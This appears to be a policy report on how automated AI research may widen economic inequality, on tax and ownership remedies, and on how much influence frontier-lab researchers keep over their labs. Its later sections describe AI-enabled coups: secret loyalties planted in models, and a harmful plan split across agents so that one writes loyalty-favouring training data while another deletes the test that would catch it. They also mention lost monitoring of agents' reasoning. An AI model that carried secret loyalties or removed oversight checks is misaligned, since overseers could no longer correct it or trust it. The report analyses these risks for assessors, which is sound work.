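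How far a lab's lead grows depends on how much further improvement each gain funds. Suppose a 10% improvement in a lab's models raises its revenue by 5%, and 10% more compute improves its models by 8%. If the lab's compute grows in proportion to its revenue, the original 10% improvement leads to another 4% (10 × 0.5 × 0.8), then 1.6%, and so on, until the lead levels off at about 17%. If each improvement instead led to a larger one, the lead would grow without limit. These percentages are invented, because there is little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI raise output.

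Labs pay for much of their compute with outside investment rather than revenue, so they can buy their next computers before customers have paid for the last ones. This speeds up the loop, but it could stop abruptly if investors lose confidence.

### When a delay becomes a growing gap

The simplest case is a group that always gets the same tools as the leader, but later. If the leader's output multiplies by *G* each year and the others trail by *L* years, then:

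leader's output / others' output = *G*^*L*

| Growth in the leader's output | Ratio with a four-month delay |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 1.14 |
| 2 times a year | 1.26 |
| 10 times a year | 2.15 |

This illustration assumes that output depends only on which model people can use. With a constant delay, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's increases only if growth speeds up. If output went from doubling each year to quadrupling, the ratio would rise from 1.26 to 1.59. The gap in money widens even at a constant growth rate. If output doubles each year, a leader on $100 million is $21 million ahead, and a year later, on $200 million, it is $41 million ahead.

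Latecomers fare much worse if they also grow more slowly than the leader. If two firms start at the same size, and one grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and the other by 1.4, the first will be about twice as large after ten years. An assessor should therefore check whether latecomers keep reaching the leader's earlier position after the same delay or take longer each time. They might take longer because they can't afford enough compute, for example, or because they lack people who know how to use it.

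### Who pulls ahead of whom

Five gaps could widen, and they don't have to move together.

| Gap between | What could widen it | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Revenue and user data improve the leader's next model | Rivals copy its methods, and investors fund several labs |
| Other firms | Early users win customers and buy more AI | Competitors buy the same tools later for less |
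| Workers | AI replaces some people and makes others more productive | People move into work that AI can't do |
| Owners of capital and everyone else | Income moves from wages to profits | More people own shares, or governments tax and redistribute |
| Countries | Profits flow to foreign owners | Local firms use imported tools well |

For example, AI might replace well-paid office staff before robots can replace plumbers. Wages would then become more equal, while the gap between shareholders and people who own nothing would widen. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that a shortage of robots may temporarily favour manual workers.

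Data could reinforce an AI company's lead over its competitors. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a data loop that strengthens as labs rely more on human feedback and model-written data. In the model, once the loop is strong enough, the industry tips towards monopoly even without anticompetitive behaviour. That is possible in principle, but labs still overtake one another, as OpenAI did when GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 at coding.

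A lead from automated research also takes time to produce benefits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the pace of progress as depending on how much a better AI model helps with research, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to raise research productivity. A lab that starts using each new model within weeks can complete several rounds of improvement while a slower rival completes one.

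Other firms already differed widely in productivity before they had any of these tools. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites an estimate by Syverson that within a typical US manufacturing industry, firms at the 90th percentile of productivity produce 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as firms at the 10th. For a four-month delay to create a gap that large, the leader's output would have to grow about sevenfold a year (1.92³ = 7.1). For most firms, how well they use a model probably matters more than whether they get it four months earlier.

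The same paper summarises Autor and colleagues' 2020 study of "superstar" firms, which serve large markets with relatively few workers. In the US industries where sales became more concentrated, productivity grew fastest, markups were highest and labour's share of income fell most. AI could continue this pattern, but it could also help small firms challenge large ones. Anthropic expects that even with today's models, a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. Its research agenda leaves open whether this will lead to many tiny companies or a few larger, more centralised ones.

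### From wages to capital

Clark expects a "capital-heavy, human-light economy". Economists would describe this as a fall in labour's share, the part of a country's income that people earn by working. The rest goes to people who own capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. In developed countries, capital's share has usually been between 20% and 40%.

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. Suppose a firm produces $100,000 per worker and pays $60,000 of it in wages. If AI doubles output to $200,000 and labour's share falls to 40%, wages rise to $80,000, while the owners' income per worker triples from $40,000 to $120,000. Workers are better off, but inequality has grown. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it studied. But that result assumes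 competitive markets. If labour's share falls because a few companies can raise their prices, wages may fall too.

In the past, building more capital has tended to limit capital's share of income. If a bakery has more ovens than its bakers can use, the last oven adds little, so the return on ovens falls and bakers become more valuable. If the amount of capital doubles and the return on each unit falls by 60%, owners as a group earn 20% less than before (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), but if the return falls by only 20%, they earn 60% more (2 × 0.8 = 1.6).

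In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robots would keep returns on capital from falling so far, because new machines would no longer need people to run them. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%, and people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they owned.

Ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and AI wouldn't make an ordinary house more productive. Many AI companies are private, so small investors can't easily buy into them. The highest income score on record for any country is 0.63, in South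 Africa in 2014, and Trammell and Patel think full automation could lead to a much higher one.

The gap would then keep growing if richer people saved more of their income or earned better returns, as they have in the past. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) argued that studying wages alone misses part of automation's effect on inequality, because automation also affects the distribution of wealth.

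### Would capital take everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would happen only if people were worse than machines at every task, or if capital kept growing faster than wages forever. But investors would keep building machines only while each new one earned enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting.

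Rapid progress makes it harder for capital's share of income to keep rising, because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and investors want another 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many already exist. Once returns fall below that level, investors stop adding machines, so capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but it is less reassuring about inequality, since a 70% share for capital would be about twice the usual level. Old chips lose value partly because new ones do more for the same money, so employers can still replace people even as the owners of old chips lose money.

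Growiec and colleagues conclude that the effect on inequality depends on how much AI can do. If some essential tasks still need people, those people become scarce and well paid, and inequality rises for a time, perhaps a long one, before falling back. Labour's share of income falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. Income then goes mainly to owners of computers and robots, because hardware, unlike software, isn't easy to copy. The companies that train models might do very well during the transition but much less well afterwards.

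Whether AI can do the whole job matters most for an individual worker. If it can, an employer has little reason to pay the worker much more than the AI costs. Agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments cost $4 to $22 an hour, though an agent may produce more or less in an hour than a person does. If agents can do every step except an essential one, the person who does that step may earn more as the other steps get cheaper.

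### Evidence so far

In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply about 0.6% fewer workers.

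Executives may miss small changes, and an average can hide a large effect on one group. Junior staff are an obvious group to check, because AI often takes over the simple tasks they learn from. Anthropic asks in its research agenda how paralegals, analysts and developers will become experts if that happens. An assessor should look at entry-level hiring separately from total employment, because a firm could stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, and its headcount would barely change at first.

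*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether AI has begun to displace workers across the economy. Growiec and colleagues cite Minniti and colleagues, who found that AI development lowers labour's share across European regions. But labour's share can fall for other reasons. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who attributed much of the earlier rise in capital's share to housing and markups. An assessor who ignored these factors could mistake their effects for those of AI.

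Coding activity has grown much faster than measured benefits. Anthropic reports that developers saved about a billion code changes in 2025 on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Useful software output can't have grown 14-fold, since many of these changes are small or replace one another. A firm can write much more code without selling more, in which case it has no extra profits to spend on compute.

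Some benefits don't appear in firms' accounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, used online experiments to measure how much people would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. They estimated that the tools are worth substantially more to users than companies earn from them. If this is right, a good part of AI's value already goes to people who own no AI shares, although they don't receive it as money.

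The argument for growing inequality between countries is mostly about the future. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused labour far more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this catch-up growth, since investors would no longer need local workers. Natural resources wouldn't make up for the loss, because they earn only about 5% of world income.

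Until automation is that complete, AI could just as easily help poorer countries, for example those with too few doctors or engineers. Much depends on who owns the AI. If a foreign company sells a country its AI services, the profits leave the country even if local firms become more productive. A government can also cut off access, as the US did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What automated AI research adds

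Most of these effects would continue even if models stopped improving. When a company replaces its call centre with an existing model, for example, that is an effect of AI in general. Automating AI research has a separate effect if it makes models improve faster, because the same delay in access then leaves people further behind, or if it helps the leading labs extend their lead over everyone else.

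Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI research to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make it at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it is rising. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity, which tend to be too high, so the true figure may be lower.

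It could also change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if AI research started to accelerate by itself, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that raise economic output. A lab could improve quickly on the narrow ones with little effect on hospitals and building firms.

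Physical bottlenecks would also slow progress. Clark expects drug trials to be one, and Anthropic notes that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, regardless of intelligence. To attribute a wider income gap to automated research, an assessor should therefore show that the leading labs' models improved faster, that the improvement extended to ordinary economic work, and that some people got access to the better models later or could afford less use of them.

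### Matching the remedy to the gap

Cheaper and open-weight models shorten the delay. If output doubles each year, cutting a four-month delay to two months reduces the leader's advantage from 26% to 12%. Shortening the delay is the most direct help for small firms and poorer countries, but it does nothing for people who have lost their jobs and doesn't change who owns the data centres. If Growiec and colleagues are right that most income will eventually go to the owners of hardware, free software won't do much to reduce inequality between those owners and everyone else.

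A government can use public compute to improve access or to spread the returns on capital, but it can't use the same hour of computing time for both. It can improve access by giving university researchers free time on the computers, and it can spread the returns by renting the computers out at market prices and sharing the income.

Redistribution also needs a new source of tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, explain that modern governments depend heavily on taxing work. If labour earns 60% of national income, a 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income. If labour's share falls to 20%, the rate would have to be 90% to raise the same amount, and few people would bother to work. They would move to taxing consumption, because that raises money from people who live on investments without discouraging investment. (As Korinek and Lockwood disclose, Korinek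 has an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, though the company had no say in the paper.)

They would tax AI tokens only when consumers buy them. A tax on tokens that firms use would raise production costs, much like a tax on machinery. Growiec and colleagues see a token tax as useful at first, but expect it to become irrelevant if AI software's share of income shrinks.

A consumption tax could miss the resources that AI systems use. Clark thinks AI-run companies may eventually trade mostly with one another, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that such systems could absorb resources without anyone consuming anything. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simple model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4% a year.

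Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital much sooner, because a flat consumption tax would still let wealth become ever more concentrated. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 20% tax on capital income means machines must earn 6.25% before tax. Firms stop buying machines that earn less, and with less equipment, workers produce less and their wages fall.

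Albrecht's argument is strong while most people still live on wages. International agreement wouldn't fully answer it, since savers can avoid the tax by spending instead of saving. The argument is much weaker for windfalls. If investors would have built a data centre for a 10% return and it earns 25%, a tax on the extra 15 points wouldn't have deterred them. But a windfall is hard to tell from a reward for risk, because the same investors may have lost money on several data centres that failed. Some companies could promise in advance to share exceptional profits, which avoids this problem but is voluntary.

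Any tax on capital also becomes easier to escape as growth speeds up. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

Governments could instead give everyone a stake in AI companies or in a fund that owns them, a policy called universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues think this would reduce inequality more reliably than a basic income, because payments would rise automatically with profits and owners would have less opportunity to lobby against increases. People would have to be barred from selling their stakes, or those who needed money quickly would soon own nothing again.

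Korinek and Lockwood value shared ownership mainly as insurance. People receive little if AI profits are modest and they still have their wages, but the payments grow if profits come to make up most of the economy, when people most need them. A government can therefore start before economists agree on whether capital's share of income will reach 40% or 100%. It still has to choose what to buy, and a fund that held only shares in AI labs could miss most of the gains if they went to the owners of chips, data centres and robots.

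## Assessing how much influence researchers keep over their labs

AI could make researchers at frontier labs, like other workers, less necessary, and they could lose influence as well as pay. As long as a lab needs them, they have some say in what it builds and how carefully. To estimate how much of that influence remains, an assessor can look at what staff have asked for and got, what the lab would lose if they left, and how much they know about what it is doing.

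### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. A researcher could use voice by complaining to a manager, refusing a task, signing a letter with colleagues, or taking a concern to a regulator or journalist.

Managers have more reason to listen to researchers who might leave and would be hard to replace. But departures can also weaken researchers' influence, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in May 2024 that eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left the company, two of them reportedly dismissed. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people, complained that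 the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's compute. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across other groups. The departures drew public attention to the problem, but they also removed many of the people most likely to keep raising it inside the company.

Researchers have this leverage because few people can do their job. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, so if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, a lab would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* adds that labs fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. A lab that fears this may drop a plan before anyone objects, so counting only public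 protests will miss some of the staff's influence.

### What staff asked for and what they got

| Case | What staff wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | An end to a military contract, and a promise never to build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The return of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board's resignation | Altman returned within days, and most of the board left |
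| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Freedom to criticise, anonymous reporting and no retaliation | Some changes in company policy; narrower legal protection in California from 2026 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help to build tools for slowing AI development | Support from the labs, but no new law by the end of November |
| Calls for a pause, September–November 2026 | A halt or slowdown in training stronger models | Executives' support for a joint slowdown, and some delays |

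Project Maven is the clearest case of staff changing a decision their managers had already made. Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of its roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter against the contract, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

It also didn't settle the question permanently. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had refused because it could have allowed domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Companies may not keep promises that staff won through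 bargaining power once those staff become easier to replace.

The OpenAI letter of November 2023, in which staff threatened to leave, shows how powerful such a threat can be. The board had dismissed Altman, and Microsoft had offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. Transformer reports that 95% of staff signed. The board could hardly run the lab without them, so it gave way. But staff used their power to restore a leader, against the only body with formal authority to remove him. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, because a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. The case is good evidence that staff could force a lab to reverse a decision, but it doesn't show that they would use that power to restrain its chief executive.

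Only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "right to warn" letter. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that banned criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements a few weeks earlier, after a public outcry, and it published a policy on raising concerns later that year. Thirteen people couldn't have stopped a lab from working, so whatever the letter achieved came from public attention.

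Far more people signed "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day the statement appeared, all from companies building frontier models. A day later, there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In the statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't call for a pause, only for the ability to slow down if necessary, and they disagree with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

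The number of signatures is weak evidence of staff influence, because management wanted the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, and OpenAI endorsed it. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman says the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and he accepts that development may have to slow. Cases where staff and managers wanted different things would be better evidence of influence.

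### Resignations and dismissals since September 2026

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Employees at several labs then urged their executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

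The timing suggests that the resignation helped, perhaps because leaving is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. But both chief executives had warned about AI's dangers for years, and their offers depended on other companies slowing down too. They also had reasons to keep going, including competition from China, plans to sell shares to the public within a year, and a fear that agreeing with rivals to slow down would break antitrust law.

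Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

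OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an internal investigation found that the researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information. It also mentions a further "significant breach of trust" but gives no details. In an open letter the day before, the researchers had said that they communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, partly because OpenAI gave the three different reasons in simultaneous meetings. That is suspicious, but outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence OpenAI is withholding.

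The dismissals may affect other staff in the same way regardless of who is right. In their letter, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside evaluators, its ability to monitor models and its culture of open discussion. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations, which required little change because they were already company policy. An assessor could check for a chilling effect by comparing how many concerns staff raised, and how often they spoke to outside safety groups, before and after the dismissals.

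By November, more than two dozen people had told Axios about disagreements at Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models. Some researchers wanted to stop training stronger models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that others worried executives would put profit first and had become "out of touch" with the risks.

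On 30 November, Amodei confirmed part of this reporting and revealed that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). It isn't known whether staff pressure caused the delay. If it did, this could be the staff's most substantial success of the year, because six weeks is a significant loss of time for a lab in a race. To find out, an assessor should ask who proposed the delay, whether managers first resisted it and, if so, what changed their minds.

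### Acting together

In 2018 and 2023, staff wanted something their employer could do alone. In 2026, many wanted a slowdown, and executives could agree in principle but point out that their competitors would carry on.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff at different labs could overcome this by making their own agreements. For example, suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a type of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic would build it first. Organisers at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. If so, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. Agreements between employee groups attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, although according to the essay this example may be on the edge of what is legal. Even with such an agreement, Meta or DeepSeek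 could still build the model.

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Losing one's job to AI is clearly a matter of working conditions, but danger to the public may not be. Employers can also hire replacements for strikers, though this is difficult when few people have the right skills. The Act doesn't protect managers, who could come to include some of the few people who set a lab's research direction.

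These tactics therefore still depend on researchers being hard to replace. Astral Codex Ten says automation could start to make them obsolete as soon as next year and urges them to organise before then. The dismissals at OpenAI also show the limits of individual bargaining power, since a company can lose three valuable people much more easily than 300.

### What a lab loses when staff leave

How much automation weakens researchers' threat to leave depends on whether AI can do the work of those who go. Suppose people produce 20% of a lab's research output and agents produce the other 80%. If AI can substitute for people, losing half the staff reduces output by half of 20%, or 10%. If every project still needs a person to direct its agents, losing half the staff stops half the projects and reduces output by 50%.

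The table adds an intermediate case, based on the Cobb-Douglas model, in which AI can only partly make up for missing staff. With half the staff gone, output falls to 0.5^0.2, or 87%, of its former level.

| How people and AI combine | Loss if a tenth of staff leave | Loss if half leave |
|---|---|---|
| AI can substitute for people | 2% | 10% |
| AI can partly make up for people | 2% | 13% |
| Every project needs a person | 10% | 50% |

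A lab can weigh these losses against what its staff are asking for. Suppose half of them threaten to leave unless the lab delays all its research by six weeks, and replacing them would take a year. If AI can substitute for them, the lab loses 10% of a year's output by refusing, or about five weeks' work, which is slightly less than it would lose by accepting the delay. If every project needs a person, it loses 26 weeks' work by refusing, so it has a strong reason to agree. This leaves out the damage to the lab's reputation and the knowledge that departing staff could take to a competitor, both of which would strengthen the staff's position.

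The calculation also shows why AI's share of the work is a poor measure of researchers' bargaining power. If people's share of output fell from 20% to 5%, losing half of them would reduce output by only 2.5% where AI could substitute for them, but still by 50% where every project needed a person. Researchers could therefore do very little of the work and keep most of their influence, as long as the rest couldn't go ahead without them.

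### Which case the evidence resembles

For research as a whole, current evidence is closer to the 50% case. METR heard that fully autonomous contributions are rare at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents do very little high-level planning. Anthropic's tests of research judgement also suggest that good researchers are hard to replace. Its best model often beat researchers who had taken a wrong turn, but in the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

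Engineers who mainly carry out other people's ideas may already be closer to the 10% case. One Anthropic employee says that now "humans have ideas", and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. OpenAI's researchers also seem to find many colleagues replaceable, since they said they would give up much of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents.

The 50% figure is also an upper estimate, because when a project needs a person, another researcher may be able to take it over. If each remaining researcher could take on 50% more projects, the lab would lose only 25% of its output (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). The extra projects would probably get less attention, which might not hurt output at first but would make mistakes harder to notice.

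An assessor could replace these guesses with a lab's own records of what happened to projects when the people running them resigned or went on long leave, and how that has changed over time. If projects used to stall for two months and now continue with agents and a part-time supervisor, researchers have lost leverage even if the lab is still hiring. The comparison should separate people who choose research directions from people who carry them out. It should also allow for planned absences, since a team can prepare for parental leave but not for a sudden resignation.

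### The argument about coups

The worst consequence of losing this leverage might be that a leader could seize power illegally and nobody could stop it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who try to seize power have always needed the help of many others, such as soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and employees who build things. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that can do their jobs would remove this check.

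This is especially worrying at a frontier lab, because its leaders control the systems that would replace people. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them. They, or someone else with enough access, could build secret loyalties into models, which might then pass those loyalties to their successors. And a small group could keep the most powerful models to itself. Among the hundreds of researchers who train a model, someone may notice such a plan and object, but that safeguard may be lost if agents do the training under the direction of a few people.

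The argument is strongest for secret loyalties, because a handful of people might be able to plant them in AI systems if AI did most of the research. It is weaker for a coup by a lab acting alone. The lab's leaders would also need to control or get past armed forces, courts and the people who supply their electricity, and replacing researchers wouldn't give them that power. A government working with a lab would face fewer of these obstacles.

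Losing staff as a check on leaders would matter even without a coup. Leaders who don't need their staff could more easily release a model that staff think is unsafe, or cut back on testing to beat a competitor. But staff are an imperfect check, because they sometimes use their power to protect a leader, as they did with the OpenAI letter.

### Fewer people, each with more power

One counterargument is that researchers will matter more as agents take over routine work, because each person will direct more of it. Suppose a lab shrinks from 1,000 researchers to 50 and every project still needs a researcher. Each resignation would then stop 2% of projects instead of 0.1%, giving each researcher 20 times as much bargaining power.

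If a lab needs only 50 researchers instead of 1,000, those who remain may benefit without being much of a check on its leaders. Leaders can more easily find 50 people who agree with a plan than 1,000, and can more easily pay them enough to stay quiet. They also decide whom to keep. An assessor should therefore ask how varied the remaining staff are and who can remove them, as well as how important each one is.

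High pay also suggests that researchers are still scarce, since a lab wouldn't pay someone tens of millions of dollars if a cheap AI agent could do the same job. But pay reflects only what a lab needs now, and a few months' lead over a competitor may be worth so much that the lab will pay heavily for a small advantage. Most of the money also goes to a few people, so it is weak evidence of the bargaining power of the rest.

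High pay can also discourage people from using their leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Most people with shares worth millions would find that difficult. When an assessor interviews staff about their influence, it makes sense to ask what each would lose by resigning.

### Could models refuse instead?

If models replace the people who might refuse a wrongful order, perhaps the models could refuse it instead. Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its model Claude should behave. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. It tells Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks.

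Under the constitution, Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it shouldn't deceive the people it works for, sabotage a task, or resist being shut down or retrained. For now, it should also essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, similarly bars the company's models from whistleblowing on their own initiative. In Hirschman's terms, models have limited voice and no exit.

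There are good reasons for these limits. A model with the biased reasoning that Claude models showed in Anthropic's four security incidents could easily accuse innocent people or block legitimate work. If models could resist correction whenever they thought their developers were wrong, a model with bad goals would also be much harder to fix.

The main objection to relying on refusal is that the people it is meant to restrain also control the model's training. A leader who wanted to misuse Claude could retrain it to comply, or use a version that had never learned to refuse. The constitution covers Anthropic's main, generally available models but allows some exceptions for specialised ones, and an internal model could be the one that matters most. Employees can change their minds too, but a company can't change the minds of a thousand people as quickly as it can retrain a model.

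Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. An excuse that gets one copy to do something wrong will probably work on most of the others, whereas some of 1,000 employees might see through it. A leader could also split a harmful plan into tasks that look harmless separately. For example, one agent could write training examples that favour loyalty to the chief executive, while another removes the test that would detect that loyalty.

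Refusal by AI models is still useful, because a leader would have to get around it and might leave evidence. An assessor can test it by giving a lab's internal models simulated orders that appear to come from the lab's leaders. Some orders should be openly wrongful, some should come with a plausible excuse, and others should be split across several agents. The assessor also needs to know who can change the models' training, since a model that refuses every order today could comply after one update.

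### Knowing what to object to

Researchers can only object to what they know about. A lab that still needed all its staff might face few objections if none of them understood what its agents were doing. This is partly because agents' work is hard to review, but people also learn about a lab by doing the work themselves and talking to colleagues.

The employees quoted in *When AI builds itself* describe losing both kinds of knowledge. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another feels on good days that "nothing I do matters", but when things break, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone in that position might sense a problem but struggle to explain it, and managers can easily dismiss a vague worry.

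Another employee says colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help running a script. Each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee calls each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Losing these exchanges could weaken staff influence, because people who help one another learn what other teams are doing and whom they can trust, and they need to know both before they can organise a protest. Coxon's resignation had such an effect partly because his colleagues were already discussing the same worries in group chats.

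Anthropic chose these individual comments and published them with permission, so they can't show how common the experience is. Automation might also help some people understand more. If agents handle the details, a researcher has time to follow several projects and may notice a pattern that someone absorbed in one of them would miss. One employee thinks people's advantage is still "seeing the bigger picture".

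A comprehension audit could test how much influence researchers keep over their lab if the auditors also asked staff which safety risks their agents' work raised, whom they would tell about a problem and what neighbouring teams were doing. If staff can explain their own project but nobody can describe how the projects fit together, they could miss a dangerous plan spread across several projects.

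Leaders can also keep staff uninformed about matters unrelated to code. Wiblin describes how Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal AI law that would have made it very hard for the government to halt a company's training. Because the draft was private, Anthropic's employees had little chance to object. After the draft leaked, critics attacked it publicly, and Anthropic promised in response to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

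### Legal protection for people who speak up

Whistleblower law can make speaking up less risky for employees who have little bargaining power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

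SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer when reporting a suspected breach of the law, but many dangerous decisions are legal. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, so it doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

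As the dismissals at OpenAI show, an employer can claim that it dismissed someone for mishandling information, while the employee believes the real reason was a safety warning. SB 53 makes such a dismissal easier to contest. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law protects only some reports, and a lawsuit can take years while the lab builds several more models.

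European law protects more people. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports that a company broke the AI Act. It applies to contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office also has a channel for anonymous reports. But the directive still protects only people who report a suspected breach of the law, and a researcher in San Francisco may find it hard to use against a Californian employer.

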